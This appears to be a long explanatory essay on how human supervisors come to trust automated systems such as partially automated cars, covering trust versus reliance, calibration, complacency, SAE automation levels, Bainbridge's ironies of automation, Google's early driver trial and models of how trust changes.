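# Human trust in automated systems: how quickly supervisors come to rely on a machine, and whether they can still take over

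## What it means to supervise a machine and take over from it

Supervised automation is a system that performs a task while a person watches it and remains responsible for stepping in. Airliners, ships and industrial plants have worked this way for decades, and some ordinary cars now do too. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, want to know whether people can do this job of watching and stepping in. Most of their evidence comes from driving and aviation, where they have studied the question longest.

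Suppose a driver is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway in a car that steers itself within the lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. It has done both without trouble for forty minutes. The vehicle in front then pulls out to pass a broken-down van standing in her lane about 300 metres ahead. The driver could see the van if she looked, but the car's software does not recognise it as an obstacle, so the car holds its speed. At about 30 metres a second, it will reach the van in roughly ten seconds.

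Nothing in the car has broken. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic, can have this limit by design. Mopar's *Cruise Control Systems*, from an owner's manual, warns that the system does not react to stationary objects such as a disabled vehicle. Machine perception, meaning what a system detects and classifies from its sensors, can differ from what a person sees in the same scene. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* documents two crashes of this general kind. Whether this driver hits the van depends on what she thinks of the car and on what she is doing with her eyes and hands, two things people tend to confuse.

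### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. If the outcome is certain, or nobody stands to lose anything, a person doesn't need to trust the machine. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, such as leaving the steering to the car, looking away, or accepting an output without checking it.

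Lee and See connect trust to behaviour through a chain from social psychology. Beliefs produce attitudes, attitudes produce intentions, and intentions produce behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, based on beliefs about what the machine does, how it works and what its makers intended it for. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than the machine saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also change behaviour without affecting trust.

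This is why a questionnaire can show trust without showing reliance. Our driver might give the car top marks and still watch the road because her children are in the back. Another driver might rate the same car poorly but spend those ten seconds on his phone because it rang. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can observe reliance directly, but not trust.

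Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), cited by Lee and See, found that people's attitudes to automation can be a poor guide to how they supervise it. They gave people a scale meant to measure a general tendency to trust automation too easily, then had them watch an automated system for failures. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on the scale caught 53.4% of the failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Choosing supervisors for their low scores would therefore have selected the worse monitors. The scale concerned automation in general, though, and trust in a particular machine may predict behaviour better.

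There is some evidence that trust as an attitude shows up in behaviour. Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, asked 90 people how far they would trust an automated car, and invited the 20 most trusting and the 20 least trusting to a driving simulator. They measured trust with a nine-item questionnaire and recorded gaze and side activities separately. The trusting group did more side activities and spent less time watching the road. But the study probably overstates the link. It compares only the two extremes. The trusting group was mostly men and the distrustful group mostly women, so trust was not the only difference between them. Some questionnaire items also come close to measuring reliance itself, such as whether the person would hand over the driving when tired, which is an intention in Lee and See's scheme.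 And participants could not take over in the simulator, so looking away had no consequences for them.

In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers on bringing people's trust into line with a machine's abilities, and note that most studies do not explicitly separate trust from reliance. They reserve "trust" for cases where we attribute intentions and could feel betrayed, so on their account we merely rely on inanimate things. That may well be how the words work between people, but the distinction between attitude and behaviour is more useful for a supervisor, because whether anyone brakes for the van depends on behaviour.

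### When trust matches the machine

Walker and colleagues argue that trust should fit the technology, and complain that some researchers still try to maximize it regardless. Lee and See describe this fit with three measures: calibration, resolution and specificity. An invented example shows why one measure is not enough.

Suppose a car detects 99% of the moving vehicles it encounters and 60% of the stopped ones. Stopped vehicles are rare on a motorway, say 10 in every 1,000.

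| | Vehicles met | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 990 | 980 | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 986 | 14 |

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual capability. If our driver's car detects 60 of every 100 stopped vehicles and she estimates 60, her trust is well calibrated. An estimate of 95 would show overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the machine can do. Lee and See expect overtrust to lead to misuse. An estimate of 30 would show distrust, which leads people to reject help they could use. Distrust can also be dangerous, as in Manchon and colleagues' example of a drowsy driver who insists on keeping manual control.

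Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose two software updates raise a car's detection of stopped vehicles from 60% to 80% and then to 95%. A driver who rates her trust at 90, then 92, then 94 has raised it by only 4 points while capability rose by 35. Her last rating is almost right, but only because the car improved. A driver who answers 65, 85 and 100 is slightly too trusting throughout, but he has noticed each improvement and would presumably notice if an update made detection worse.

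Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the machine at the right moment. Lee and See call the first aspect functional specificity, and the table shows what happens without it. A driver who thinks of "the car" as one thing and keeps an accurate tally will correctly conclude that it detects between 98 and 99 of every 100 vehicles. Her trust in the system as a whole is calibrated almost perfectly, but it is nearly 40 points too high for the van stopped in her lane. The average hides this because stopped vehicles make up only 1% of what the car meets, even though they account for over a quarter of what it misses.

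Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to moments in time. Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control* warns that in bends the system may fail to detect a vehicle in its own lane and may accelerate to the set speed. If detection of moving vehicles fell from 99% on a straight road to 85% in a bend (invented figures again), a driver with high temporal specificity would trust the car less when entering the bend and more when leaving it. A driver with low temporal specificity would trust it the same amount throughout, based on its long-run average.

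This arithmetic calls for two cautions. First, people do not think in percentages, and there is no obvious way to convert a mark on a six-point questionnaire into a detection rate. Walker and colleagues concede that researchers usually judge calibration and seldom measure it against an objective standard. Second, calibration alone does not settle how much to rely on a machine. A driver may correctly believe that her car detects 99% of moving vehicles, but if she takes this as permission to read, she misjudges the stakes, because missing one vehicle in a hundred adds up to many misses on a motorway.

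### Failing to look, and looking without acting

Suppose the driver does not brake. Two quite different things may have happened.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, so that a failure is missed or noticed late. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, drivers may sample the road rather than stare at it continuously. Whether they are complacent depends on whether they look often enough for the hazards that might appear. If our driver glances up once every fifteen seconds and the van is in view for ten, there is about a one in three chance that she never sees it, even before we allow time for braking. Having longer to notice a failure does not guarantee that anyone will. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned.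 The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Or she may have looked straight at the van and left the car to deal with it. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. Here the output is the lack of any warning or braking, which she takes to mean there is no problem, even though the van is in plain view through the windscreen.

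Writers often blur these terms, and Walker and colleagues note that "complacency" is also used to mean overtrust. The terms seem worth keeping apart because overtrust is an attitude, while complacency and automation bias are behaviours that call for different remedies. An alarm that makes the driver look up counters complacency but may do nothing about automation bias.

Whether the machine announces a failure also matters. In one of SAE International's examples, a camera fault stops a lane-steering feature from detecting lane markings reliably. The car displays a malfunction message and the feature switches itself off, so the driver knows that she must steer at once. This is an announced failure. A silent failure is one that the machine does not detect or does not announce. The overlooked van is a silent failure, because the system could not warn the driver about a van it had not detected.

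ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international counterpart of J3016, excludes from "system failure" any momentary lapse that comes from the inherent design limits of a driver-support feature. Driving on towards the van may therefore not count as a failure. Engineers have reasons to separate a defect from a known limit, but the driver has to avoid the van in either case, so it makes sense to use "failure" for both.

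### What Levels 2, 3 and 4 ask of the person

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full, everywhere). The scale is better read as a list of jobs for the human than as a ranking of how clever the car is, which is how people often read it. The three levels in the middle each give the person in the driver's seat a different job.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person is still the driver. She must supervise what the car handles, detect and respond to whatever it doesn't, and take over the whole task immediately when necessary, with no guarantee of a warning. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes her role as "you drive, you monitor". PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, adds that this holds even when her feet are off the pedals. The car in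 our example is Level 2, so its driver is responsible for responding to the van from the moment it comes into view.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all of the driving within set conditions, such as congested traffic on certain motorways. SAE International calls the person a fallback-ready user. She may look away, but she must respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume control that SAE International now calls a "request to intervene". SAE International's standard calls the required state receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring, since people can notice a fire alarm without having been watching it. After the request, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds. She is also supposed to notice an obvious failure without any request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, but not a less noticeable one, such as a mirror glass that has fallen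 out.

All this assumes that she responds to the request. Inagaki (2018), in *レベル 3 の自動運転* ("Level 3 automated driving"), considers what happens if she misses it, or hears it but is still working out what to do when time runs out. If the system then switches off, neither the machine nor the human is in control. The 2021 standard describes a remedy in which the vehicle brings itself to a controlled stop in its path if the driver fails to respond for a prolonged period.

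In a Level 3 car, detecting the van is entirely the machine's job. If the machine misses it, the system has no basis for issuing a takeover request, and the person, who is allowed to be reading, has no duty to look up. There may then be nobody to catch the silent failure, whereas at Level 2 a human is assigned to do so, however well or badly she does it.

At Level 4, high automation, the person is a passenger, which NHTSA summarizes as "you ride". Within its operating conditions, the car must handle its own failures, if necessary by bringing itself to a safe stop. It may prompt the passenger to drive but cannot depend on her taking over. This avoids most of the problems with human takeover, because the design no longer requires it.

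The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one vehicle can offer a driver-support feature on the open road and a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam. The same person may therefore change roles several times on one journey. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine on the subject, a contributor to the standard insisted that nothing lies between the levels and that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus". That is correct by the standard's definitions, but the standard uses the levels to assign roles, and ISO and SAE International are explicit that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. Calling someone the supervisor therefore establishes that she should act, but is not evidence that she will.

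Our driver has ten seconds and a clear duty to take over. She has also spent forty minutes watching the car handle everything it met, and that experience is real but limited. The question is whether someone who has repeatedly watched a machine succeed is still a dependable backup when it fails.

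## Three views of what a human supervisor can do

Researchers, engineers and safety investigators disagree about what a human supervisor can do, and most lean towards one of three views. On the calibration view, people can learn how far to trust a machine if they can see enough of what it does. On the erosion view, a supervisor whose machine rarely fails gradually loses the attention and skill she will need when it does. People who hold the enforcement view accept that supervisors drift, but think that monitoring, training and rules can keep them doing their job.

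Someone can hold parts of all three views, but they lead to different car designs. A calibration theorist would have the car show the driver in our example what it had and hadn't detected ahead. A regulator who favored enforcement would have it sound an alarm when she looked away. The most committed believers in erosion would not sell her the car until it no longer needed her supervision.

### Trust can follow capability

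Nobody who uses a complex machine understands all of it. Lee and See argue that trust makes up for this by letting people decide when to rely on something they cannot fully check. The designer's job is then to make that trust accurate. The idea owes much to Bonnie Muir, a psychologist who from the 1980s applied theories of trust between people to people working with machines. She and Neville Moray found that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently, so people can evidently judge controllers separately.

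Supervisors need information to judge when to trust a machine, and Lee and See sort this information into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and whether the supervisor is using it as they intended.

Our driver has forty minutes of information about the system's performance, but only in moving traffic, so she does not know how it handles stopped vehicles. If she also knew something about its process, namely that the software picks out other vehicles partly by their movement, she could work out that a broken-down van might be a problem without ever having met one. She could reach the same conclusion from the system's purpose, since a car built to follow traffic does not necessarily avoid obstacles.

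Lee and See emphasise that people use what they know about how a machine works to predict its performance, and use its performance to guess how it works. Trust based on several kinds of information can be quite stable, but trust based on only one is often volatile. This suggests that overtrust may not be the driver's fault, since she has generalised from the only evidence anyone gave her.

Lee and See advise designers to show operators how the machine has performed in the past and how that performance varied with the situation. They also recommend showing the machine's intermediate results in a form operators can follow. A car's display, for example, might draw every vehicle the software has detected. A driver who saw a van through the windscreen but an empty lane on the display would know that she had to brake. Lee and See also recommend teaching operators how reliable they can expect the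 machine to be and what it is intended for. They suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice, if people can understand it well enough to use it properly.

There is some evidence that supervisors use a machine better when they understand how reliable it is. Pilots who knew that an aid for predicting aircraft movements was not completely reliable divided their attention sensibly between the aid and the raw data. Training on how reliability varied with the situation improved the trust that air traffic controllers placed in their decision aids. People will also rely on a machine with a known fault, which makes sense if they have learned to work around it.

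The calibration view also accounts for distrust, which the other two tend to neglect. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, meaning overreliance on automation, from disuse, meaning its neglect or underuse. Misuse can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Lee and See's examples of misuse include pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to intervene as it crashed their Airbus A320. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

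False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley explain that designers often cause them by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose a seemingly good alarm checks for a condition that is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks. It catches 99% of real cases and sounds falsely in only 1% of the others. In a million checks, it will sound about 10,100 times, but only 99 of those alarms will be real. Someone who has to answer about a hundred alarms to find one danger will understandably start ignoring them.

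A remedy for misuse can therefore cause disuse. If drivers are frightened enough about their cars, some will switch off equipment that would have saved them. Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate whatever they can without considering the effect on people, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. They argue that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. So for calibration theorists, whether people manage well with a machine depends on how it is designed.

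That condition may be hard to meet. Lee and See describe studies in which trust rose for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a website's cool colours and balanced layout. Pilots followed an aid more blindly when it included detailed pictures. A realistic drawing of the road on the dashboard could likewise persuade our driver that the car detects everything. She would also have to compare the display with the road, which is itself a form of supervision. Lee and See call their design guidance tentative, and that seems right.

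### A reliable machine makes an unreliable supervisor

The classic statement of the erosion view is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about operators in process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people expected.

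She begins with a designer who thinks that human operators are unreliable and should be eliminated. The designer automates everything he knows how to automate and leaves the remaining tasks to the operator, though he may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. These tasks usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Bainbridge points out that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become inexperienced again. When he takes over, he cannot easily tell whether an odd reading means the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his last action.

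Operators' knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and this kind of knowledge develops only through use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned to do the work by hand, and that later generations would not have had that training.

Even an operator who has kept his skills needs to know what is happening now. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over suddenly can't prepare this way. He can act quickly on very little information, or he can try to understand the situation first, though there may not be enough time.

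Bainbridge thought a supervisor could not keep watching closely. She cites laboratory vigilance studies, which test how long people can look out for rare events, and concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone has to notice when the alarms fail, and that person will not watch them effectively either if the alarms have worked for a long time. Some managers made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

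Even an attentive supervisor cannot check certain decisions as the computer makes them, because the company installed it to make those decisions faster and with more information than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls the supervisor's task impossible. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is odd to rely on human judgement to check them.

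Finally, when a person must take over, something has probably gone wrong. The process then needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. The automatic system may also have hidden the problem. For example, a controller might keep a tank at a steady level while its pump slowly fails, by opening a valve a little further each hour. The level looks normal until the valve can open no further, and the operator then has to deal with the whole problem at once. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

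Together, these steps lead to her central paradox, that automation gives the operator a task only someone already in control could do. They also lead to what she calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which need a person least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

Not all of this applies equally well to cars. Our driver has probably parked and driven through town by hand this week, and she will not have lost the ability to brake after forty minutes on the motorway. Her immediate problem is that she has lost track of the traffic around her, so she may not know whether there is a lorry beside her or a gap to swerve into. Skill decay would matter more for people who rarely drove by hand or never learned to do it well. A motorway also gives her more to watch than a steady dial would, although very little of it requires her to act. Bainbridge's paper is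 mainly an argument supported by other people's studies, so it gives good reasons to expect trouble but does not measure how much.

Bainbridge proposed that operators take hands-on control for a period in every shift, practise in simulators, and have computers that support their decisions. She insisted on a reliable automatic response only for failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought that nobody should build the plant. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to her legacy, goes further in defence of the operator. It argues that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, though few of its own solutions would work without that variation. This is a fair warning against reading Bainbridge as a case against people, because the same flexibility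 that lets an operator's attention wander also lets her deal with a fault that nobody wrote a procedure for.

### Google's commuters

A well-known example of the erosion view comes from Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo and which decided to remove the human. In the autumn of 2012, the project had a car that could drive itself on freeways. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes what happened when the engineers lent the car to people outside their team.

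The volunteers, all Google employees, used modified Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commutes. They drove to the freeway and merged by hand, settled into a single lane, and then switched on the self-driving feature. The team told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention 100% of the time because they might need to take over at any moment. The volunteers signed forms promising to do so and knew that cameras would record them. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, which relays a 2019 account by John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive at the time, adds that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to keep their eyes on the road. Google would take the car away if they broke the rules.

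People who tried the automated cars liked them. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family after work. A man who loved driving his sports car, and had scoffed at the idea, was happy to hand over the tedious part of driving. But the cameras recorded someone turning round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone while the car was doing 65 mph. According to Jalopnik, others texted, put on make-up or used a laptop, and one fell asleep.

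Two former Google engineers gave reporters a more extreme account, in which people climbed into the back seat, climbed out of an open window and kissed while the car was moving. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in 2017 that a Waymo spokesman denied this account but confirmed the search for the laptop and referred to other "egregious" acts.

Google said it gave up on shared driving partly because drivers were inattentive. The team considered ways of keeping them engaged, but was discouraged by studies in which people took between five and seventeen seconds to regain control, and by the worry that a driver who took the wheel might not understand the traffic around her. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that Krafcik later raised the same worry, which is similar to Bainbridge's, when he told reporters that taking over is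 hard for people who "have lost contextual awareness". The 2015 post also gives another reason, which is that a fully self-driving car can carry people who are unable to drive.

Astro Teller ran Google X, the laboratory that housed the project. His summary of the trial gave D'Addario (2015) the title for an excerpt of a Wall Street Journal report, *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not*. Teller said the company had realised that humans could not be a backup for the computer. He called this an "existential" blow, because the team had thought it was finished and now had to design a different vehicle. In the speech published by Waymo (2019), Krafcik said that drivers had become "too comfortable, too quickly", and drew the general rule that the better a driver-assistance system gets, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

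The usual figure for "too quickly" is five minutes, which comes from Chris Urmson, who led the project at the time of the trial. Its source is a July 2016 report that one newspaper ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Will Tesla or Google pull ahead of competition?* (2016). In it, Urmson says that "within about five minutes, everybody thought the car worked well", and that people then simply trusted it. According to the report, he said this earlier that year on a panel, which it does not name.

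Urmson was in a good position to know, but he was recalling the event several years later, and nothing suggests that anyone timed it. His five-minute figure describes how soon people decided that the car worked, and they may still have watched the road for days. He went on to say that it "got to the point" where people did ridiculous things, which sounds like a later stage, and the 2015 post describes surprises over the following weeks. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the figure as the time people took to stop watching the road.

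The accounts differ on basic facts. The 2015 post and Teller put the trial in the autumn of 2012, whereas Dave reports that the filmed tests took place in 2013, at up to 56 mph. *Google's Autonomous Car Chief*, a report on a 2016 talk by Krafcik, mentions about 100 employees, while Jalopnik mentions a handful. Krafcik said the company changed course a couple of days after someone fell asleep. But Niedermeyer (2019) says in *Dr AutoPilot and Mr Autopilot* that the company had decided against the product by the end of 2012, citing a book by the Google consultant Larry Burns. There may have been more than one round of tests, or people may have misremembered. Krafcik joined the company only in 2015, so he was passing on what others had told him.

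Google published no data from this internal trial, so there are no figures for how many volunteers looked away, for how long, or how often the same people used their phones when driving themselves to work. The last figure is needed for comparison, because ordinary drivers also text. Google employees who volunteer for a prototype may be unusually keen on technology. The company also had a commercial reason to tell the story, since by 2015 rivals were selling the kind of feature it had abandoned. If the cars performed flawlessly, as Teller said, the volunteers never faced a failure, and Google inferred from their inattention that they would not have been able to take over.

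Still, unlike participants in simulator studies, the people in this trial were on a real freeway, and their lives depended on the car. They had promised to watch and knew about the cameras, but some of them stopped watching. It's hard to dismiss that as an artefact of the laboratory, even without knowing how many did it.

John Leonard, a mechanical engineer at MIT, calls the idea of a human as a reliable backup "a fallacy" in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's report. Jalopnik goes further and claims that a Level 2 system is either too faulty to be useful, or it works and drivers trust it too much. That leaves out a system that works and makes the driver keep watching.

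### Supervision can be enforced

Supporters of the enforcement view would point out that Google does not seem to have tried correcting drivers in real time. The company had people promise to pay attention, recorded them breaking that promise, and threatened to take the car away. None of the published accounts mentions a car that detected a driver looking away and immediately warned them. Niedermeyer, who strongly defends Google's decision to abandon the product, argues that it would have been irresponsible without an enormous amount of work on driver monitoring and on limiting where the system could operate. That work is roughly what supporters of enforcement want done.

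Safety boards have held this view for years. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's system for steering and keeping speed, hit an articulated lorry in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found, Just Auto reports, that the design permitted the driver to rely too much on the automation, allowing him to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways the manufacturer had warned against. If a different design might have prevented prolonged inattention, the manufacturer is responsible for its choice of design. Insurers' research bodies, such as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, make similar arguments.

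On this view, a promise or a warning is not a safeguard, because people predictably ignore both. David Strickland, a former head of the US road safety regulator, told the Los Angeles Times that a safety evaluation has to consider how people could misuse a technology, and that companies must build in protections. Paul Reynolds, a former engineering executive, said in the same report that if customer education is all that keeps a product from being dangerous in normal use, the company is not taking safety seriously. Enforcers therefore want the car to check that the driver is paying attention. Bainbridge mentions a similar proposal from 1981, before these cars existed, that a computer should track operators' eye movements to make sure they were scanning their instruments properly.

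Training is another part of the case, and aviation is the model. Airlines train crews in simulators, test them regularly, and give one pilot the explicit duty of monitoring while the other flies. Bainbridge herself recommended frequent simulator practice and regular manual control, so her argument can be read as a description of the support a supervisor needs. Some experimental evidence supports regular manual control. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants became substantially better at detecting the automation's failures after taking back a monitoring task from it for ten minutes. It is less clear whether this approach would work for motorists, since most of them will never use a simulator and nobody retests them.

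Rules can also limit the supervisor's job to one that a person can do. Hot Air's *The high-stakes race to rid the world of human drivers* (2015) describes a Mercedes feature that follows the traffic ahead in a jam, but only below 37 mph. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette described a Level 3 Audi, then about to go on sale, that had the same limit and gave the driver 8 to 10 seconds' warning before they had to intervene. At low speed there is more time to react and a mistake does less damage. The manufacturer switches the system off where it is weak, while a calibration theorist would ask the driver to learn where that is.

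Hot Air reports that carmakers argue against waiting, on the grounds that adding driver assistance step by step improves safety now and eventually leads to full autonomy. Tesla told the Los Angeles Times that its software learns from experience on the road, so early users make the streets safer sooner. Its customers had driven about 209 million kilometres on Autopilot before the Florida crash, but a single death is weak evidence about the underlying rate. One observed event is statistically compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6.

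It is fairer to compare partial automation with the driving it replaces. Stefan Heck, whose company sells equipment for monitoring drivers, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that inattention was a factor in about half of the roughly 40,000 road deaths in the United States the previous year. Suppose, using a made-up figure, that partial automation with good safeguards would prevent 2% of road deaths on balance. Waiting ten years for cars that need no driver would then result in about 8,000 deaths that could have been prevented. If the technology instead made drivers so inattentive that deaths rose by 2%, releasing it ten years early would cause about 8,000 additional deaths. The carmakers' argument therefore depends on whether partial automation reduces deaths overall, which depends partly on whether enforcement works.

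The enforcers also differ in what they want. After the Florida crash, KQED reported, Tesla stressed that drivers had to acknowledge explicitly that the system was new and still in a "public beta phase", and said that Autopilot was improving but not perfect. This approach relies on the driver's consent, much as Google had tried to do with its forms. A safety board that blames the system's design is asking for much more than consent.

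Bainbridge's remark about the log also applies to the enforcement view. A camera can check that a driver's eyes are on the road, but she may not take in what she sees, just as the plant operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were. Enforcement could also reduce the benefits of automation. Google's commuters arrived home less tired, perhaps because they had stopped paying attention. A car that made them watch as closely as the law requires might be safer, but it would probably also be less attractive to buyers.

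### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The three camps expect different things to happen when a person starts to supervise a machine that usually works:

| Question | Calibration view | Erosion view | Enforcement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does trust form? | It depends on what people can see and what they already know | Very fast, usually before anyone has met a serious failure | Perhaps fast, but safeguards can limit what people do about it |
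| Does trust track the machine's limits? | Yes, if people can learn where the limits are | Badly, because a good machine seldom reaches them in view of the user | Not dependably, so the machine should refuse to work beyond them |
| Does watching decline? | Mainly where trust exceeds capability | Yes, and more so as the machine improves | Yes, unless something interrupts the decline |
| Can people take over in time? | Often, if they know which failures to expect | Often not, because they lack practice and a current picture | Yes, if the system keeps them attentive and gives them enough time |
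| Does monitoring their attention help? | Somewhat, but it does not teach them the limits | Little, because it checks the eyes and not the understanding | Yes, and it is the main safeguard |

The calibration view would be in doubt, at least for drivers, if people with a clear display and good training still trusted a car equally to handle moving and stopped vehicles. The enforcement view would lose its main practical claim if attention alarms made drivers look up but did not reduce crashes. The erosion view would be weaker if supervisors of very reliable machines caught rare failures about as well as supervisors of mediocre ones. A decline in watching would not settle much by itself, since some researchers argue that it is reasonable to check a dependable machine less often.

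The answers could also differ between settings. An operator with several minutes to diagnose a fault can use knowledge that would not help a driver with ten seconds, and an airline can require training that a car dealer cannot. The answers may also change for the same person over time. A new user might trust her car too much in the first week and learn its weak points by the end of the year, in which case the erosion view would describe her first week and the calibration view her later driving. She would still be at risk during that first week. If trust settles within about five minutes, her level of trust is set before she has had most of her early experience with the car.

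## How soon trust forms, and how much observation would justify it

Urmson gave his figure of five minutes from memory. Researchers have to ask people about their trust repeatedly while they use a machine to find out how it changes, but in most studies they ask only once, at the end. The few studies with repeated questions have found that trust usually rises quickly while a machine works, falls faster when it fails, and often recovers. Whether people are justified in trusting a machine so soon depends on how much a short run of successes can prove.

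### The pasteurisation plant

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray ran an early experiment of this kind, in which participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle's *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), each participant controlled two pumps and a heater, any of which could run automatically or by hand. Over three days, the participants completed 10 training runs and 50 further runs, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On runs 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

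Operators' trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray then built a model that predicted trust from the plant's output, whether a fault had occurred, and the operator's trust one run earlier. Because trust depends partly on its previous level, it takes several good runs to recover after a fault, even if the pump works perfectly on the next run.

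Bonnie Muir and Moray also used a simulated plant, in experiments published in 1996, and found that trust grew for as long as the automation made no errors. Proctor (2023), in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, cites both pairs of researchers for the finding that even small errors that don't harm overall performance lower trust. The operators' reaction seems sensible, because a pump that makes a small, harmless error now may make a serious one later.

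### Trust as a running tally

A small model captures much of this behaviour. It keeps two running totals, *a* for evidence that the machine works and *b* for evidence that it doesn't, and calculates

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

In this invented example, a newcomer starts with totals *a* and *b* both at 2, meaning that she has no strong opinion either way. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b* because failures affect people more.

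| | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After ten successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| After one failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| After ten more successes | 22 | 5 | 0.81 |

Ten successes do not quite make up for one failure. She would need 18 to bring her trust back to 0.86. Each new event also changes her trust less as the totals grow. If she had seen 100 successes before the first failure, her trust would have dropped only from 0.98 to 0.95.

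Yang and different co-authors have published a more elaborate model, in which trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution. This is a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1, with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an average of *a* / (*a* + *b*). The researchers report that the model predicts people's ratings better than earlier models did.

Their own experiment suggests that a failure should count about three times as much as a success. The researchers showed 75 adults a series of pictures and then gave them 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen and one they hadn't. For each pair, participants chose a picture, saw which one an algorithm recommended, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was right. They then marked their trust in the algorithm on a line, which the researchers converted to a score out of 100. A correct recommendation raised trust by an average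 of 1.2 to 1.9 points, and a wrong one lowered it by an average of 3.7 to 5.0.

The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and nobody told the participants which. After 40 pairs, which took most people about nine minutes, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 respectively. People can evidently learn a machine's reliability quickly if it fails often and they find out at once. A driver whose car fails once in several thousand miles has much less evidence of how reliable it is.

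In the same data, the algorithm sometimes recommended the wrong picture after a participant had chosen correctly. Trust fell by 5.0 points if she followed the advice but by only 3.7 if she kept her own answer, although the algorithm had made the same mistake. So a driver supervising an automated car may lose too little trust in the car when she brakes in time for a van it failed to detect, because no harm resulted.

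Averages can also hide differences between people. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors and report whenever their trust went up or down. The researchers fitted each person's reports with a model that allowed trust to respond differently to good and bad performance. About 33% of people lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, 8% lost it slowly and regained it quickly, and 59% showed no strong tendency either way. These shares are rough, since the 8% is only about four people and the researchers settled on three groups partly because finer sorting left some people in groups of their own.

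Even a small minority like this matters for safety, because a failure could barely change their trust. If our newcomer counted each success as 3 and each failure as 1, her trust would reach 0.94 after ten successes, and a failure would then lower it only to 0.91.

### The first drives

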